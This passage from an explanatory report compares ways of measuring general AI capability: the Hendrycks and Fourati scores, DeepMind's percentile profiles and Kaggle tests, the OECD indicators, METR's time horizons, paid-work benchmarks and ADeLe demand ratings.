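Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with results on other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to the 6% it scored on a hard reasoning benchmark. This support is weak because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and puzzles like these don't test hearing or memory from one day to the next.

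The method also gives odd results for people. Someone who can neither hear nor speak might score zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else. The simple sum would be 90%, but Fourati's formula gives about 38%. Few people would accept 38% as a measure of this person's general intelligence. Because the formula treats all ten domains alike, it cannot reflect the difference between a missing sense and a missing memory.

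Still, Fourati is right that the ordinary average understates how much some weaknesses matter. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0% to 30% while everything else stays the same. The ordinary average rises by only 3 points, while the new measure rises by 31, from about 23% to 54%. A model that began to remember its users and its own mistakes would probably be a bigger advance than 3 points suggests, but nobody has shown that it would be as big as 31 points suggests. Testing that would require comparing models' ability profiles with their performance on real work.

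### Google DeepMind's percentile profiles

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten faculties and propose reporting a result for each, with no total, which avoids the problem of averaging across domains. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and suppressing habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

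The list draws on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients as well as test scores, so it is less likely than factor analysis to miss a distinction between abilities. Patients with amnesia, for example, can learn a new skill with practice but fail to remember facts. This suggests that learning skills and learning facts are separate, which test scores from healthy people might not show.

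Testing would proceed in three steps:

1. Give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
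3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of those people that the system outscores, along with the uncertainty in that figure.

The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. Testers could add up the task results within each faculty, but Burnell and colleagues think item response theory could be more informative.

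One profile in the paper is above the human median in all ten faculties. Few people in the comparison sample would match it, even though half of them are above the median in any single faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If scores followed the normal distribution and each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in eleven.

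The framework also treats memory differently from *A Definition of AGI*. A system that saves notes to a file every evening and reads them the next morning can say what a user told it yesterday. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, and would test this one with its built-in tools, so they could give it credit for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably see the notes as another workaround. Burnell and colleagues admit that tools can spoil a test, since a model that looks up a historical date online is not showing that it remembers the date. They would decide case by case and let the human participants use the same tools, which in the notes example would mean allowing them diaries.

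### Tests from the Kaggle contest

DeepMind's paper profiles hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000.

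One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), it measures how well a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when that confidence is low. The company's researchers designed the test and ran it on eight leading models. Separating the two abilities is useful because a model can rate its confidence accurately and still answer when the rating is low.

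Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won a prize for executive functions. One of its designers, writing as zxsimon, describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may need a new plan. One version of Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It identified this as a mistake, but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

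In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures do well against which opponents, and in some versions the answer changes during play. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but checked the alternatives for about ten more turns, and the rules had reversed by the time it committed to its choice.

These failures look like weaknesses psychologists test for, such as poor cognitive flexibility. But zxsimon doubts that the results show how a model would do in real work, and notes that a different prompt might have produced better play. Also, only five people tried the battle games for comparison, and all of them found the games easy.

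DeepMind's percentages would not work well with a sample of five people. Scores could change only in steps of 20%. And if all five people win every game, a system that also wins every game outscores nobody and gets 0%, the same as a system that always loses. A larger sample would not fix this for tasks that nearly everyone can do, which Burnell and colleagues want to include. Testers would need to count ties separately or also report the share of tasks solved.

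DeepMind has since released another test on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, announced on 24 November (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). Its 544 prompts check whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Most benchmarks measure the hardest problems a model can solve, which can hide unreliability. A model that gets an easy question right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for finding more tasks that leading models fail. The exam could help to estimate the random variation in a model's answers, one of the uncertainties that Burnell and colleagues want testers to report, but it does not show where a system would rank in a human population.

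### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 as a beta version, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. The indicators cover nine human abilities: vision; manipulation; robotic intelligence; language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. Each has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine, and level 5 covers everything that people can do with the ability.

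Hendrycks and colleagues give points for tasks, and DeepMind would compare scores with a sample of people. The OECD instead asks experts to find the highest level at which AI performs reliably. The experts use formal tests where these exist, along with competitions and studies of individual systems, and fill the gaps with their own judgement. This lets the OECD cover abilities such as creativity and social interaction, for which good tests are scarce. But the evidence is weakest for the highest levels, which matter most as AI improves. Benchmarks are common for the middle levels, while ratings at the higher levels often depend on expert estimates.

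The levels run from easiest to hardest for AI, and a rating of 3 implies that AI can also do everything at levels 1 and 2. That works only if AI acquires abilities in the expected order. If a new kind of system managed some tasks at level 4 but failed at level 2, no single rating would describe it well. Some scales also compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, so level 5 may not represent the same standard on every scale. The OECD plans to make these comparisons more consistent, or to explain why they differ.

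The OECD's proposal also differs from the other two because its ratings describe the state of the art, and no single system has to meet them all. One program might earn the rating for language and a robot the rating for manipulation. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. As the scales stand, nine specialised systems could together meet that benchmark even if none of them were general.

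The OECD rated AI between levels 2 and 3 on all nine scales, but the experts finalised those ratings in November 2024, seven months before publication. The ratings are of little use for judging AI in late 2026. The OECD scheduled its first update for early 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts to cover abilities that public benchmarks miss, and planned to start developing tests for the missing levels in 2027. The ratings are harder to keep current than an ordinary benchmark because each new model requires a fresh judgement, not just another run of the same questions.

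### From abilities to jobs

The main practical use the OECD has in mind is estimating which jobs AI could affect. Its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* describes a method for doing this. Experts on a sample of jobs would decide what level of each ability the work requires. AI tools and statistical methods would extend those judgements to the tens of thousands of tasks in O\*NET, a US database of about 900 occupations, and its European counterpart. Analysts would then calculate the gap between what each job or task requires and what AI can do.

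In its teaching example, the OECD tentatively judges that adapting lessons to students' different needs requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. If AI were at level 3 in all three abilities, subtracting its level from those required would give gaps of 2, 2 and 1. If it were at level 2, the gaps would be 3, 3 and 2.

Adding or averaging those gaps into an index would be risky because the levels are ordinal. Moving from level 3 to 4 may take a year in one ability and ten in another. Counting the abilities in which AI falls short is safer, because the count would stay the same if someone renumbered the levels while keeping their order. Here AI falls short in all three, whether it is at level 2 or 3. But the count is less informative, since it does not distinguish small shortfalls from large ones.

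The OECD would treat full automation of an occupation as technically possible if AI meets all of its requirements. If AI meets only some of them, people and AI might divide the work. The conclusion that full automation is possible is too strong if the ratings come from different systems. A care assistant has to talk, see and lift things in the same job, so a chatbot and a separate robot arm might each be good enough in its own area and still be unable to do the job. The OECD does not claim to predict whether AI will replace workers. It would ask people in each occupation whether society wants AI to do a task at all, whether suitable systems exist or are being developed, and what workers would need to change.

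### Where the lists disagree

The three lists all cover language, reasoning, memory and vision, although they divide these up differently. Beyond these, they differ on what counts as a separate ability and sometimes on what to measure.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and long-term memory | Two domains, storage and retrieval | Two faculties, learning and memory | One indicator, together with knowledge |
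| Working memory | A domain | Part of executive functions | No separate indicator |
| Mathematics | A domain | Part of reasoning and problem solving | No separate indicator |
| Attention | No separate domain | A faculty | No separate indicator |
| Metacognition | No separate domain | A faculty | An indicator, together with critical thinking |
| Social ability | Spread over several domains | A faculty | An indicator |
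| Creativity | Partly covered by producing ideas quickly | Partly covered by other faculties | An indicator |
| Speed | A domain | Measured separately from the faculties | No separate indicator |
| Physical movement | Left out | Part of generation | Two indicators |

Some of these differences come from what each group wants to know. The OECD is interested in jobs, many of which are physical, so two of its nine scales cover robotics and handling objects. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement because they want to measure only the mind. DeepMind doesn't count speed as a faculty because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. It would still measure speed, since a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

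Creativity is harder to fit into such a list. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure it objectively as a separate quality, because people disagree about whether a new piece of work is good. They would instead test abilities that contribute to it, such as cognitive flexibility and knowledge. The OECD rates creativity directly and relies on experts to judge the evidence.

These choices can change a model's total considerably. If Hendrycks and colleagues dropped speed, GPT-5 would score 54 out of 90, or 60%. If they kept it and added two physical domains, where a model without a body would presumably score zero, GPT-5 would score 57 out of 120, or 47.5%.

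Fourati's measure is even more sensitive to how abilities are divided into domains. GPT-5 scores 0 out of 10 for storing long-term memories and 4 out of 10 for retrieving them. Merging the two into one domain, which is closer to how the OECD treats memory, gives a score of 2 out of 10 and removes the only zero. The simple average over the nine remaining domains is then 61%, up from 57%, but Fourati's measure rises from about 23% to 54%. This increase is as large as the one from the imagined improvement in GPT-5's memory, even though the model has not changed.

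## Scoring AI by how long its tasks take people

Scores based on a list of abilities depend on how the designers divide up the mind. Measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person avoids that choice. A two-hour task can be programming, research or translation, and nobody has to decide which abilities it requires.

An hour is also a unit that everyone understands, and the same scale covers tasks that take anywhere from seconds to weeks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary benchmarks can't show a long-term trend, because AI soon aces each new test and its scores on the harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks and takes the clear trend it produces as a sign that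 it measures something real.

The best-known version is METR's time horizon. Wall Street investors now study METR's chart of it for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They include:

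| Task | Time a skilled person needs |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips | 8 hours |

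METR first times professionals as they attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

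The AI then attempts each task about eight times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which in terms of doublings is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−s(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here P is the AI's chance of success, t is the task's length for people, and h is the AI's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. The slope, s, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is close to the item response model, except that a task's difficulty comes from human working time instead of the AI's own results.

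Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Its chance of success is 65% on a 6-hour task and 35% on a 24-hour one. For an 80% chance, the exponent must be −1.386, so the task must be 1.386/0.6, or about 2.31, doublings shorter than 12 hours. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is 12/5, or about 2.4 hours. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

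A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average over such tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

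### From two seconds to 27 hours

Most of the figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure is from the first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and the Claude Mythos Preview figure is from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR has changed its tasks and calculations over time, so small differences between figures mean little.

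| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

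Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated a tenfold yearly rise after METR updated its tasks in January, but projected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. The November estimate does not yet show a slowdown.

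Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the original trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 27 hours takes 2.6 more doublings, or about nine months at the recent pace, which would bring the date forward to the second half of 2027.

It is less clear what a month-long horizon would mean. One of the paper's main authors discusses this in a January note on its limitations (METR, 2026). People usually collaborate on projects that last months, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with people. The results therefore cannot show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would give a human employee.

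### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that a model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so METR had too few failures to set a firm upper limit on the estimate.

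As an ordinary benchmark saturates, the best models' scores bunch together near 100%, whereas on METR's they spread out and small changes to the test can move them a lot. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the 12-hour figure without the publicly available tasks and got 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop mostly showed how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

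The choice of curve also affects the result, and can make a model's horizon shorter when its performance improves. As a test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved the 50% point out to longer tasks. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

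The original set already had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 took between one and four hours, the range in which most of 2025's progress took place. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). No task took over 30 hours. From May, METR's website warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

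Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to take it on. *BRIDGE* (2026) explores predicting human times from AI models' performance, which would be cheaper than running a new human study for each benchmark. But human times are useful partly because they are independent of AI results, and times predicted this way would be less so.

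METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation, and that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too. But METR has to mark each attempt as a pass or a fail to plot its curve, and people may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful or an argument is good.

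### Whose hours count

In *Against the METR graph*, the essayist Nathan Witkin argues that METR's human testers were too few and too unrepresentative to support its results, and complains that METR relied on its peers. METR's own description partly supports this. Its testers had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Only 286 of their 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded, and METR used only the times from successful attempts.

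*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much this matters. Taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual testers differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A constant error in METR's human times would not change the trend. If the times were all three times too long, every horizon would fall to a third of its published value but would still double just as often. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could happen, since METR estimated the length of most of the longest tasks, and about one in five of its estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. ErnestScribbler also could not check whether METR had given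 the harder tasks to stronger testers. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they would for a typical tester, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Familiarity with the work makes a bigger difference. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The contractors' times fitted the AI's results better than the maintainers' times did. At those ratios, a two-hour task on METR's scale might take someone familiar with the project between 7 and 24 minutes. METR recommends thinking of its testers as new hires or freelancers.

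Witkin is right to distrust the exact number of hours, but the criticism of the sample gives much less reason to doubt the rate of growth.

### Whether time measures difficulty

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in 2025 to using time as a measure of difficulty, since copying a thousand addresses by hand could take a day without being hard. METR deals with this example by excluding work that people could easily split up, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But this rule does not help when a task is hard for people and easy for AI, or the reverse. Ord notes that AI struggles with some simple spatial problems that people solve quickly, but quickly does other work that would take people an extremely long time.

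Time horizons vary widely between fields. METR's note on limitations reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. For making coffee in the real world, it gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes. A reported horizon of 12 hours is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of work, much as a single total score hides differences between abilities.

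Even within software, a task's difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time it takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate this relationship. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

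Although duration is a ratio scale, the time horizon is not a ratio scale of ability. The uneven relationship between horizon and ability also affects claims about acceleration. Even if a model's ability improved steadily, its horizon would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes. The leading models crossed most of that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024. The uneven relationship cannot explain rapid growth after that, when horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

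Witkin also objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, quoting the paper's own list of differences from real work. Software can score all of the tasks automatically, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or carry heavy penalties for mistakes. To check how much such differences matter, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy tasks, though software could score even METR's messier tasks.

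Marcus is mainly concerned with reliability in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. A 50% success rate is a low bar, and Marcus points out that Mythos would have looked much further from the limit of the test at 80% or 95%. METR concedes in its note that some jobs are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

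In the earlier example, extending the curve to 95% success would cut the horizon from 12 hours to about 24 minutes. The true figure could be quite different, because METR has too few tasks to measure it. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect system would never reach 99%.

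### Tests built from paid work

Some researchers avoid artificial tasks by using work that people already do for money. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance software jobs, has payouts totalling more than $1 million. OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it, even though harder jobs usually take more hours and so might be expected to pay more. METR's note says its author doesn't know why.

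OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work and produced a finished piece for each, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which. At launch, they judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than the human's in just under half of cases.

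A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and game development. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system at launch produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects.

These launch scores are too old to describe AI in late 2026. The large gap between them comes partly from the design of the tests. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for GDPval's tasks. Many of the projects required video or three-dimensional models, whereas GDPval leans towards documents, spreadsheets and slides. The tests also judge work by different standards. A report with a serious mistake can still beat a worse human version, but a client may reject it.

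More recent evidence comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of its own research tasks that agents completed unaided, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Drawing METR's kind of curve through OpenAI's figures for two bands gives a rough horizon for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
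| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they come from extending the curve far below two hours. Still, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. On METR's original tasks, by contrast, the two horizons had grown at almost the same rate.

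In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam focuses on the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI completes 80% of the time. Naam estimates this time horizon at about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert a pooled index of benchmarks into METR's time horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the charts badly mislead people about both AI's current ability and its growth.

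Part of that gap may arise because OpenAI and METR time different people. If OpenAI bases its task lengths on its own researchers, who know the work, its estimates will be shorter than METR's for the same task. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and adjusting for that difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. This is only a rough guide, because the factor comes from a small set of tasks in one organisation. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects how much messier real work is.

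METR has also tried comparing costs instead of times. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR first tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

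Six AI models had up to $10,000 each to spend on improving an already highly optimised version. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster respectively. The human cost is very uncertain, but unlike METR's time horizons, it includes work on ideas that failed. Two of the contest's most active contributors said such ideas took up most of their time.

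## Scoring AI by what each task demands

Two tasks can each take a person an hour, one because it needs a long chain of logic and the other because it needs specialist knowledge of tax law. A time horizon treats them alike, so it can't explain why an AI system passes one and fails the other. Lexin Zhou and colleagues instead rate every task for how much of each ability it requires, and place AI systems on the same scales. They introduced this method, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026.

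### The case for demand levels

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system whose levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of the same abilities. The system should fail because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. An average score would not predict or explain this failure. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't help predict which of two AIME problems it will solve, even if one is much harder.

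If demand ratings work, researchers can rate questions from a school exam, an AI benchmark and a new test on the same scales, and so pool them. They also need to rate a benchmark only once, and can then profile any system for which they have question-by-question results.

Unlike in item response theory and factor analysis, a system's score also does not depend on which other systems took the test. One factor analysis of language models found three factors and another, done months apart, found one, most likely because they covered different models.

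The scales also have no upper limit. If AI masters every level 5 question, testers can add questions at levels 6 and 7 without rescoring older systems.

### From rubrics to an ability profile

ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics, which are written instructions for rating a question from 0 to 5+ on one scale. Each rubric describes every level and gives three example questions for each. The rubrics draw on research into people, animals and AI, but leave out some standard human abilities, such as processing speed, that the researchers consider uninformative about machines.

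| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Mental abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences, such as mathematics; applied sciences, such as medicine and law |
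| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere); volume (based on the time a competent person needs) |

One question can have very different levels on different scales. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for modelling other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

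Atypicality and volume are on the list because test designers often make questions harder without requiring more ability. Suppose a question combines ten easy sums and gives credit only if all ten answers are right. A system that gets each sum right 90% of the time will pass only about 35% of the time, although no sum has become harder. ADeLe also records a nineteenth value, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess is wrong (75% for a question with four options).

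OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, rating each question on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. About a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional subjects, according to the list in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

Next, an AI system answers the questions, and the researchers plot how its success rate falls as the demand on one scale rises. Since most questions need several abilities, each point includes only questions that rate no higher on any other scale. For knowledge of natural sciences, this leaves 3,785 questions. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the points, and the system's ability is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, that level is 4.3 in the natural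 sciences.

Unlike an average, this ability score does not depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each level 5 question would lower that average to below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score of 4.3.

Repeating this for every scale gives the ability profile. Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, the best of which was OpenAI's o1. Larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in having more knowledge. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at logic, quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. All 15 models are now old, so their profiles matter less than what they show about the method.

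The strongest models scored above 5 on some abilities, although the battery has very few questions that hard. Their success rate was still above 50% at level 5, so the researchers had to extend the curve beyond the data by adding an artificial point with no successes at level 20. That point gets half the total weight in the fit, so an ability score of 6 or 7 depends partly on this assumption.

The questions can become too easy for AI models, even though the scales may never saturate. The o1 model already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and today's models would presumably do better. The researchers plan to add harder questions and a second rubric that divides level 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

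### What the ratings show about benchmarks

A good test of reasoning should have questions that require many different levels of reasoning and little of any other ability. Many of the 20 benchmarks fail at least one of these requirements. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on almost every other ability, and several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of levels.

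For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also rated benchmarks that other researchers had used as evidence that language models can or cannot reason. They include:

| Benchmark | Typical reasoning level | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary mathematics) | 1 | Very little |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 2–3 | Mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 3 | Specialist knowledge |
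| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed tasks) | 3–4 | Long, unfamiliar questions |
| OlymMATH, hard version (olympiad problems) | 4 | Mathematical knowledge, some length and novelty |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4–5 | Mathematical knowledge, length and novelty |

These ratings help explain why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI models can reason. A small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scores nearly 100% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with low reasoning demands, but 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard one. Someone who looked at only one of these tests could conclude that the model reasons well, from GSM8K, or that it can't reason at all, from hard OlymMATH. On the demand scales, its success rate falls as the questions move from level 3 to level 4.

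A harder test does not always require more reasoning. GPQA Diamond, the harder subset of GPQA, demands more knowledge than the full set but slightly less reasoning. AI developers still cite scores on it as evidence that their models can reason.

Zhou and colleagues also challenge *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper that tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Success collapsed as the number of discs grew, which the paper took as evidence that the models were not really reasoning. The ratings suggest that extra discs mainly add volume, while the reasoning level stays between about 2 and 4. This argument is persuasive only if one accepts the rubrics' definition of reasoning. A critic could reply that carrying out a long chain of steps without mistakes is part of reasoning well.

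### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings can predict success by training a separate predictor for each AI model. Each predictor learns from the 19 values for each question and whether the model answered it correctly. They compared these predictors with two others that use the wording of the question. One uses GloVe, an older method that represents words as lists of numbers, and the other is a version of Llama trained for the purpose.

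For a simpler comparison in their supplement, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5 and used only that rating to predict success.

Each score below is the probability that a predictor gives a random question the model got right a higher chance of success than a random one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. The scores are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones.

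| Questions to predict | 19 values | GloVe | Trained Llama | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| From unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| From unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

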